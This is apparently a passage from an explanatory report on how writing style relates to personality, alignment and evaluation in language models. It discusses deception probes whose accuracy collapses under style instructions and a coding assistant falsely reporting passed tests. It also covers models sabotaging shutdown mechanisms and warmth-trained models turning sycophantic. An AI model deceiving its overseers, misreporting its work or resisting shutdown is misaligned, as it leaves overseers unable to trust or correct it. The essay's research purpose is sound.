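| **Average** | | | **0.50** |

Replacing six neutral words in the 300-word text with words such as "hate" and "furious" raises the rate of negative emotion words from 1% to 3%, its rescaled value from 0.25 to 0.75, and the agreeableness score from 0.50 to 0.60. Agreeable people generally use fewer angry words, so these words should lower the score, not raise it. Sun and colleagues' published formula does not reverse the value for this category, though their program may.

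The score has other weaknesses. Two of the five categories, tentative words and words expressing certainty, count towards both extraversion and neuroticism, which are supposedly separate traits. A text's score also depends on the other texts in the comparison. If one unusually cheerful introduction had a positive-tone rate of 20%, the rescaled value for the 8% in the example would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, even though that text had not changed.

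Sun and colleagues then gave models all five traits at once, at various strengths. The next table shows the average correlation between the intended strength of a trait and each measure of it.

| Method | Questionnaire | LIWC score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a detailed description of each trait | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Prompt with adjectives | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Personality vectors, best version | 0.65 | 0.30 |
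| Adjusting individual neurons | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The method with the highest correlation on the questionnaire had the lowest on LIWC. The two measures don't capture the same thing, so a developer's choice between them could decide which method looks best. The mismatch might be due to LIWC being a poor measure just as easily as to a gap between what the models claimed about themselves and how they wrote.

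A model asked to introduce itself may also simply state its personality. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* They assigned pairs of models high or low levels of the five traits and had them debate subjects such as free public transport in turns of under 50 words. The models had to show their traits without mentioning them.

In these debates, labels based on LIWC matched the assigned level of openness at most 51% of the time, about what chance would produce if the two levels were equally common. Measured agreeableness depended partly on the opponent. GPT-4o matched its assigned level 65% to 68% of the time against GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3, but only 52% of the time against a DeepSeek model.

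Bhandari and colleagues also used language models as judges to infer the traits. Three of these judges recognised high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness more than 90% of the time but were clearly worse at recognising low levels, which suggests they tended to give the more flattering answer. The judges barely agreed with each other about extraversion, with kappa values (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) from 0.10 to 0.29.

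### Personality or stereotype?

A sceptic could argue that a model told to be extraverted simply writes the way readers expect extraverts to write. Readers treat weak cues to personality in human writing as strong ones, and models learn from text by people who share those expectations.

Han and colleagues' results support part of this objection. They gave models prompts such as "kind, cooperative, compassionate" or "critical, argumentative, harsh" and put them in four situations: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. They compared 17 LIWC measures that a meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues had linked to personality in people. They report that all of the differences were in the direction found in people.

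That record is suspiciously good, because the links in people are so weak that several would probably be reversed in any small sample. The models also exaggerated the links, with positive-emotion words making up about 10.3% of the text by agreeable models and 4.6% by disagreeable ones.

In the table, models with high neuroticism use fewer negative-emotion words than models with low neuroticism, 2.5% against 4.3% in small talk. This is marked in the table as the usual human pattern, but the human pattern is the opposite, so the labels are probably reversed.

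Cues that readers misunderstand offer the clearest way to tell personality from stereotype. Observers associate words such as "maybe" with conscientiousness, although people who use them more rate themselves as slightly less conscientious. If the models were copying readers' expectations, the conscientious ones should have used more of these words, but in small talk they used fewer (1.3% against 1.8%). This is only one cue, and the evidence about observers is thin, but it suggests that the models were not simply reproducing readers' mistakes.

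The word counts also did not reflect the situation. Agreeable models used positive-emotion words at almost the same rate in small talk as in an angry dispute. Other measures distinguished the models more clearly in some situations than in others. When a language model rated the conversations, it found the largest personality differences in small talk and the decision about artworks.

The prompts did change behaviour. In the refund dispute, agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while disagreeable buyers mostly gave up less than 10%. But telling a model to be "cooperative" directly requests concessions as well as a friendly tone, so the result doesn't show that tone would predict concessions in a model told only to sound friendly. The study was also probably small, since its agreement rates are all multiples of 10%. The 20% of agreeable buyers who reached a deal may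 have been two out of ten.

Sun and colleagues and Han and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure expressed personality, which is a fair answer for many purposes. A game designer who wants a cheerful innkeeper needs players to find the character cheerful, and an exaggerated stereotype may work better than a realistic extravert. Li and colleagues wanted more realism and had some success. Supervised fine-tuning brought the correlations among a model's trait scores closer to those found in people than prompting did.

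Sun and colleagues conclude that their vectors affect a model's "underlying personality representation" as well as its wording. Their best evidence is that vectors made from English dialogues also changed the questionnaire scores of Korean and Chinese models, so the vectors must contain more than a list of English words. But they could contain a stereotype of a personality, which a model can express in any of these languages. To show that the vectors changed a disposition, Sun and colleagues would need to measure what the models do when nobody is asking about their personality.

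### Can training a style change alignment?

Training a model to write differently might also change how it behaves, even if style is a poor guide to alignment. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The best-known example involved training models to write insecure code.

In 2025, forum posts by Woodruff and Bostock raised the possibility that harmless but unusual training data could have a similar effect. Woodruff used unpopular aesthetic preferences and Bostock used text about excrement. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on the text about excrement.

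These percentages depend partly on the judge, so they do not establish how much the model's behaviour changed. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

A small change to the cut-off can matter because judges may give round scores more often than others. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, giving 40 of them less than 30 and another 60 exactly 30. The rate of misaligned answers is 4% if "misaligned" means below 30, but 10% if it means 30 or below.

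The judge may also react to tone. If a model answers a request for a dinner suggestion with a crude joke and a good recipe, a judge might mark the answer down although the advice is harmless. A polite reply that suggests a poisonous mushroom is still dangerous. Many studies of emergent misalignment use judge prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful", which could make a judge more suspicious of unusual language. The same problem arises when researchers train a model to swear. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another 2025 forum post, distinguishes the effects of such training from those of insecure code in its title.

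Training on any unusual material can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, including its safety training, so even a real change in behaviour would not show that a taste for bad art leads to bad morals. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the two rates as a baseline. A researcher who trains a model on harmful data should check how much of the effect also appears after harmless but unusual training.

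The evidence on warmth is stronger. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and tested them on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A medical answer can be checked for accuracy whatever its tone, so a judge's dislike of the style is unlikely to explain the result. Training for a style changed behaviour here, in a direction readers might not expect, since many people take warmth as a sign of good character.

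### What pirate speech does to a lie detector

Some researchers try to detect deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of from its words. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for false ones. On new examples of the same kind, the probes distinguished the two conditions almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then added an instruction to write in a particular style. The table shows the AUC for three of the eight styles, with model size in billions of parameters.

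| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of all eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

Every style reduced the probe's performance to roughly chance in the 27B model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the signals the probe relies on.

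This collapse depended heavily on which of the model's successive processing layers the probe used. The first test of the 27B model used activations from layer 27. In a later test at layer 34, the AUC for pirate speech was 0.895 and the mean for all eight styles was 0.92. The 4B model's mean also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91. The often-quoted pirate result therefore applies to one probe at one layer and should not be taken as a fixed property of large models.

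Kumar also trained the probe on examples in four of the styles and tested it on the other four. For the 27B model, the mean AUC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.983. Kumar compares this with the original 0.485 and concludes that more varied training data solves the problem. But a probe at layer 34 without the extra training already scored 0.921 on those four styles, so most of the recovery came from changing the layer, and the extra training added 0.062.

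It is also doubtful that the probes detect lying. When told to lie, the models still gave the correct answer 29% to 41% of the time. The probes scored these failed lies just like the successful ones, so they probably detect the instruction to lie. They could help someone find out that a model has been told to lie, but not whether its answer is false.

Word frequencies in the models' answers were even less informative. A separate classifier that Kumar trained on them had an AUC of about 0.56 for the 1B model, 0.55 for the 4B model and slightly below 0.5 for the two largest. This counts against using word choice to catch a model that has been told to lie. It also complicates Kumar's suggestion that the probes had learned differences in surface style, because the wording apparently differed so little. The probes may instead have picked up traces of the system prompt in the activations, and a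 second instruction then disturbed those traces.

The probes also did not find a general sign of deception. When Kumar tested the 27B probe trained on factual lies on deception in role-play, its AUC was 0.46. On a third set, in which the model's answer contradicted its own apparent belief, the AUC was 0.147. This is far enough below 0.5 that the probe usually gave honest answers the higher deception score.

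Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes from an earlier study for false alarms. They wrote test examples that were all honest but had surface features associated with deception. They argue that such probes can respond to villainous characters, role-play, negative language or talk of high stakes. For example, a probe might flag a model playing a villain who correctly names the capital of France.

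### From a misleading answer to an intent to deceive

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed when it never ran them. The statement is false and the user may well rely on it. Gupta and colleagues describe four kinds of explanation that could apply to such behaviour:

- The instructions were ambiguous, and the model treated "confirm that the tests pass" as a request for a sentence.
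- The model was continuing a role or story in which the tests had passed.
- Its training rewarded finished tasks, so it learned to report success.
- It had a goal that misleading the user would serve.

Only the last is deception in the ordinary sense. The same words could result from any of them, so analysing the report's style can't settle which is right. An experimenter would have to change the circumstances, for example by making the instruction unambiguous or removing the reward for finishing, and see whether the false reports stop.

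Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to complete their task, so the sabotage is much weaker evidence of self-preservation than it first seemed.

Tests of deception are often ambiguous in a similar way. If a benchmark gives a model a role that calls for lying, a model that lies may just be following instructions. Gupta and colleagues also found that 18% of the scenario prompts in *DeceptionBench* did not contain the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. Judges can agree even when they are guessing, so the 97.1% agreement with human judges that *DeceptionBench* reports does not make up for the missing facts.

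A false report does the same harm to a user whether or not the model meant it, so a developer has good reason to withdraw an assistant that invents test results. Gupta and colleagues do not ask for proof of intent before anyone acts, only for evidence that fits the claim. Counting false reports is enough to show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is scheming. The cause still matters for the remedy, since clearer instructions might fix the first problem in the list but would do little about the last.

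### Style as an alarm

The best case for monitoring style is that it could help detect changes in a system, which requires no claims about character. A developer could give a model the same prompts every day, measure the style of its answers and investigate if the numbers change. An unexpected change would suggest a difference in the system, such as in its weights, its system prompt or the software that runs it. This is a reasonable approach because models have recognisable styles, and even a different way of prompting can detectably change them.

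It also avoids judging single texts, because a developer can collect thousands of answers. For two equal groups of independent answers, the number needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

For a difference of 0.2, that is about 392 answers before the change and 392 after it.

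An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some indirect support. When they subtracted a personality vector from a model to reverse a trait, its questionnaire answers began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". They took this as a sign that the subtraction had also damaged the model's general ability to hold a conversation. A monitor that counted such phrases would have detected the change, which in this case was worth investigating.

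But a style alarm would often go off for harmless reasons, such as a new instruction to write shorter answers. It could also miss serious changes. In Kumar's experiment, a classifier based on word frequencies could barely distinguish the models' honest answers from their attempted lies.

Rare misbehaviour is especially hard to detect from averages. If a faulty update makes one answer in 1,000 harmful, and those answers differ in style from the rest by three standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.003 standard deviations. By the same formula, the developer would need about 1.7 million answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

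## What happens when style sways a judge or becomes the score?

Style features can predict quite well how people will grade a piece of writing, but they become less reliable once writers or model training optimize for them. Automated essay grading has the longest record of both the successful prediction and the loss of reliability.

### Grading essays by computer

Ellis Page, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. His *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) distinguished "trins" from "proxes". A trin is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is a feature that a computer can count, such as the share of uncommon words, and that serves as a proxy for the trin.

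At least four teachers graded each of 272 school essays, and Page used regression to weight 30 proxes so that they predicted the grades as closely as possible. The table shows six of the proxes. The last column compares two essays that the same students wrote about a month apart.

| Prox | Correlation with grade | Correlation between a student's two essays |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.61 |
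| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Number of words in the essay | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | 0.65 |

Average sentence length was one of the students' steadiest habits, but it had almost nothing to do with their grades.

Together, the proxes correlated with the grades at 0.71. In a stricter test, Page took the weights from 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. He then compared the computer's scores with those of four teachers. Every pair of scorers, including those with the computer, correlated between 0.44 and 0.61, so the computer agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with each other.

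The same 30 counts predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) almost as well as their ratings of style (0.73). Counting commas can't detect an original idea, so teachers probably also gave fluent writers credit for creativity. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order.

Later developers reported similar agreement. Thomas Landauer, who led a different grading project, told Education Week in 1998 that his program agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Such results apply to essays by students who were trying to impress a teacher, so they don't show what happens when writers are trying to get a high score from the program.

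### Nonsense with a top score

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates to find out. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. A typical sentence is "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 of these essays to a practice website for the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The site used e-rater, a grading program from Educational Testing Service (ETS). Every essay scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays on the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

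The scores make sense given what e-rater counted. It measured vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words. According to Perelman, it measured organization and development by the number and average length of the essay's parts.

ETS researchers responded with a detector for BABEL essays, described in Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and confirmed that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version, with new measures of grammar and coherence, lowered some scores but still rated the essays far too highly. The detector made no errors in separating BABEL essays from real ones in 41,260 test cases. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, according to the paper's table. The abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks. Human graders had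 given 89 of the 90 flagged essays a score of 1 or less.

They also point out that students are unlikely to write such gibberish in an exam, and that human graders provide a safeguard. On the GRE, both e-rater and a person grade each essay, and a second person steps in if they disagree. The essays that got top scores on the practice site would therefore not have kept them in the real exam.

Perelman answers that students don't need a generator, because test-preparation companies can teach them to write at length and memorize impressive words. BABEL essays and real essays hardly overlapped on e-rater's measure of rare words, so the detector could succeed by recognizing a vocabulary more extreme than any student's. A moderately padded essay would look normal to it. Human graders would not fully correct for the padding either, because if a person gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 5, the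 two scores may count as agreeing and the student gets 4.5.

How much a student could gain is less clear. In an ETS experiment that both sides cite, researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Real exams provide some evidence, since e-rater scored GRE essays by test takers from mainland China 0.6 standard deviations higher than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools, where students memorize long passages, might be one reason.

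### Choosing text to train on

Developers of language models also use style features to select web pages for training. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae et al., 2021) describes the rules used for DeepMind's Gopher model. DeepMind removed any page with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with an average word length below 3 or above 10 characters. A page also had to contain at least two of these stop words: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with".

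The text about the dog and the cat in the first section would pass the stop-word rule because it contains "the" and "and". It would fail the rules on text length and, at 2.9 letters a word, word length, even though its English is correct.

Passing or failing these rules implies much less about a text than an essay grade does. *FineWeb2* (2025) explains that stop words do not indicate quality, but that a page without them is probably gibberish, boilerplate or in another language. It keeps the two-word minimum and extends it to other languages by listing each language's most frequent words. The lists are set by a frequency threshold rather than a fixed length because German, for example, has "der", "die" and "das" where English has "the". *AboutMe* (2024) found that more web pages failed the rules on document length and repetition than failed the other Gopher rules.

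Rae and colleagues chose not to train a classifier on examples of good text, such as Wikipedia, because it might favour one social group or erase some dialects. Many developers have since added such a classifier. The recipe for the DCLM-Baseline dataset first applies rules like Gopher's, then removes duplicates and uses a classifier to pick the best of what remains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied each stage to a sample of web text. The stop-word rule alone kept 50.4% of it, all the rules together kept 13%, and the full recipe kept 2.1%.

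They then trained models on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered text. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped larger models. The stop-word and word-length rules could not have caught those pages, because shuffling words doesn't change either measure.

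This doesn't make filters obsolete. The sample had only 670 million tokens, so the strictest filter left about 14 million, which were repeated many times in training. For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using no filter may become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. By their approximation, that is enough to train a model with about 700 trillion parameters on the collection once.

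### Voters and judges who like long answers

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It ranks models by these votes, so anything that sways voters affects the ranking.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) measured the effects of length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

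Developers use LLM judges because human votes are slow and expensive, but these judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Rating factual accuracy separately from other qualities improved the LLM judges' evaluations but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. A judge's reaction to tone may also distort studies of alignment, such as the experiment that trained a model to swear.

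Models can learn these preferences too, because developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train a chatbot. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, reward models can favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data are enough to create a significant bias. A chatbot trained on scores that favour lists will learn to use more of them, whether or not they help the reader.

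### How style control works

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\theta$ and predicts the chance of a win from the difference in strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added a term for style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot \Delta_{\text{style}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the first section, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to a difference in style. For length, the difference is relative:

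$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

A 20-token difference therefore matters much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens ($\Delta = 0.33$) than when they have 500 and 520 ($\Delta = 0.02$). With several features, each has its own $\gamma$.

Suppose model B is slightly stronger, with $\theta_A - \theta_B = -0.2$, and $\gamma$ is 1. The chance that A wins depends on the lengths:

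| Length of A's answer | Length of B's answer | Δ | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 45% |
| 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 200 | 600 | −0.5 | 33% |

If A usually writes three times as much as B, A wins most of the votes, and an ordinary ranking puts it first. The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of strength because lengths vary from vote to vote. It estimates $\gamma$ by comparing votes on answers of similar length with votes on answers of different lengths. The ranking then uses only the strengths, which put B first.

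If A's answers were always three times as long as B's, votes between the two would not be enough to separate the effect of strength from the effect of length. An evaluator would have to estimate the effect of length from votes on other models, assuming that length affects everyone's votes in the same way.

### How the rankings moved

When Arena first controlled for length and formatting, in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts.

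In the best-known case, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard in April 2025, and it reached second place. Arena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, changed its policies and added the public version of Maverick, which ranked around 32nd. The experimental version also fell when Arena controlled for emojis and tone, as did Grok-3, while Claude 3.7 rose. But the two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style, so the gap between their ranks doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

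Style control remains in use. In a post titled *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that Arena's published style-controlled data lacked the 2026 model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

Arena does not apply the same correction everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

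### Can style control remove real merit?

Thoroughness often makes an answer longer. Suppose voters care only about completeness, and complete answers are usually three times as long as incomplete ones. The regression will still attribute the complete answers' wins to their length. A model that always answers completely could then rank no higher than one that never does.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The same problem applies to tone, since better answers may also be more positive. Some people also enjoy a lively answer, which benefits them even if it contains no extra information.

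One reply is that leaving style out of the model makes an assumption too, namely that everything voters like about long answers is real merit. That is hard to believe of LLM judges, at least, given evidence that they prefer a wrong answer to a short one. Publishing both rankings avoids having to choose. Someone picking a chatbot for casual use may prefer the ordinary ranking, while a company that will reformat every answer may prefer the controlled one.

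Only an experiment could settle how much of the effect reflects merit. Researchers could pad an answer without changing its content, then show voters either the original or the padded version at random. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of this kind. Until someone does, the controlled ranking gives stronger evidence that style matters than it does about exactly how good each model is.

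### Judging a speaker by dialect

Style control can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure, and dialect is easy to overlook. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models judge people by how their dialect appears in text. They used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standardized American English. "She be working late" and "She is usually working late" would be such a pair. They also used unpaired texts to check that the results held for more natural writing.

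The matched pairs avoid the main weakness of style control, because the content stays the same while the style changes.

Hofmann and colleagues gave the texts to GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with more negative adjectives, such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standardized American English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standardized American English.

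The prejudice was hard to spot by asking directly, because some of the same models described Black people in mostly positive terms when asked about them. Training on human feedback had improved these answers without removing the bias against the dialect.

All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current ones. But other models show the problem in German too. In 2025, Bui and colleagues compared sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions and found that every model they tested was biased against dialect speakers. Naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did, the reverse of the American pattern.

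Simpler programs can also penalize a dialect. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human graders did. He suggests this happens because e-rater is good at detecting non-standard verb forms but misses many of the errors with articles that other groups make. Like false accusations of using AI, these lower scores harm people whose ordinary writing differs from the program's standard.

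### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In Page's essays, word length correlated with grades at 0.51, probably because students who read widely tended to know longer words and write better. A student who memorizes a list of long words can raise the measure without reading widely.

The damage depends on how unevenly students are coached. If coaching raised every student's average word length by the same amount, scores would rise but the correlation would stay at 0.51. If some students got much more coaching than others, the ranking would become less accurate. For example, if coaching added as much variation in word length as there was before, and was unrelated to how well students write, the correlation would fall to $0.51/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.36. Perelman's concern that wealthier students can pay for better coaching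 is therefore also a concern about accuracy.

Model training can exploit a measure much more thoroughly than a student can. A student has one evening to learn some impressive words, but a developer can adjust a model over many thousands of scored answers, and any bias in the reward influences each adjustment. Meta deliberately customized a model for human preference, but a developer who only wanted better answers could unintentionally end up with longer ones in the same way.

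Selection can cause the same problem even when no writer is aiming at the measure. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gao, who found that filtering training data too aggressively can make a model worse and suggested Goodhart's law as the reason. A mild filter mostly removes gibberish, but a very strict one keeps only the pages that score highest on the classifier, which may be those most like its examples of good text rather than the most useful.

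The stop-word rule has held up better because almost any real English page passes it, so honest writers have no reason to change anything. But it doesn't protect against spam written by a language model, which will also contain plenty of "the" and "of".

Under Goodhart's law, aiming at a measure can still work. A student who learns new words may learn to use them well, and a model that writes longer answers may include something useful. But the measure's old correlation with quality is no longer evidence that this has happened.

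Scores that measure behaviour instead of style can also reward the wrong thing. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on what happens when they carry out tasks, including a "steerability" score for how well they respond to correction. At first, the score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September.

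## How can a style measure be tested before anyone relies on it?

Psychologists have long had to check whether a questionnaire measures what its makers say it measures, and most of their checks also work for a style measure. Consider an invented case. A developer has made 50 fine-tuned versions of one language model. Behavioural tests show that 25 of them have become misaligned, in that they ignore limits the developer set and report work they never did. An engineer notices that these versions have a lower MTLD, so their vocabulary is less varied, and that they write "I" more often. The engineer combines the two counts into an index:

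$$\text{index} = z_{\text{I}} - z_{\text{MTLD}}$$

The z-scores compare each version with the average of all 50. The index separates the misaligned versions from the well-behaved ones with an AUC of 0.90. The engineer concludes that a fine-tuned model with a high index has become misaligned. All the figures for this index are made up.

### What does the claim predict?

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) advised researchers studying qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, to set out a network of predictions linking the quality to things people can observe, and then to check them. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation if the scores also correlate with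 friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with the students' career aims.

The engineer needs to test the claim with predictions of the same kind. For example, if the index measures misalignment, the misaligned versions should still score higher than the others when a system prompt tells all of them to write formal prose. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the engineer should give up the claim if such predictions keep failing.

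People who build tests for language models often don't check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it, and simply pointing out that the tasks were realistic could count as evidence. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

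### Correlation or cause?

The psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. In *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, Bandalos (2018) uses a definition from the American testing standards that also ties validity to proposed uses.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this tradition to computer systems. It treats validity as a matter of degree and counts the consequences of using a score as part of validity. One of its examples is a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Cost was a poor measure of need, even if the program predicted it well.

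Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden object in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that validity theory relies too much on correlation. By their definition, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because older children have bigger feet and more schooling, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability. The index could correlate with misalignment in the same way if something about the training changed both the models' writing and their behavior.

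Borsboom and colleagues are right that the engineer has to show that the attribute causes changes in the measure, and on their view an experiment is better evidence of this than another correlation. Their definition also raises the question of whether misalignment is a single attribute, since a model that flatters its users may never misreport its work. Even a measure that responds to the right attribute can be too imprecise for the decision at hand, just as a thermometer can detect a fever but can't tell a doctor whether the patient has flu.

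### Stability on repeated samples

The easiest test is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by their students' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

The engineer can collect two batches of answers from each version and correlate the two sets of index scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 for new answers to the same prompts and 0.85 for new prompts of the same kind, but 0.40 when one batch contains answers to coding questions and the other contains personal advice. The 0.40 is a failure because it means the index depends heavily on what users ask. The engineer could still use the index on a fixed set of prompts, but the claim would apply only to those prompts.

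If the developer retrained a version between the two batches, a change in its score may reflect a real change in disposition rather than an error. A stable score can still be irrelevant, as average sentence length was to the grades of the school essays Page studied.

### Agreement with the right measures

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a more demanding test. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method.

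For the engineer, the second trait might be informality. The table shows made-up correlations across the 50 versions.

| Index compared with | Trait | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of misreported work | Same | Different | 0.60 |
| Rate of contractions, such as "don't" | Different | Same | 0.85 |
| Human ratings of informality | Different | Different | 0.80 |

The index has a correlation of 0.60 with misbehaviour, but it correlates more strongly with informality, even when people, rather than a program, rate the informality. An engineer who checked only the first correlation would think the index worked. The second leads the engineer to check the training data, where the texts that made models misaligned were casual forum posts and the harmless ones were formal manuals.

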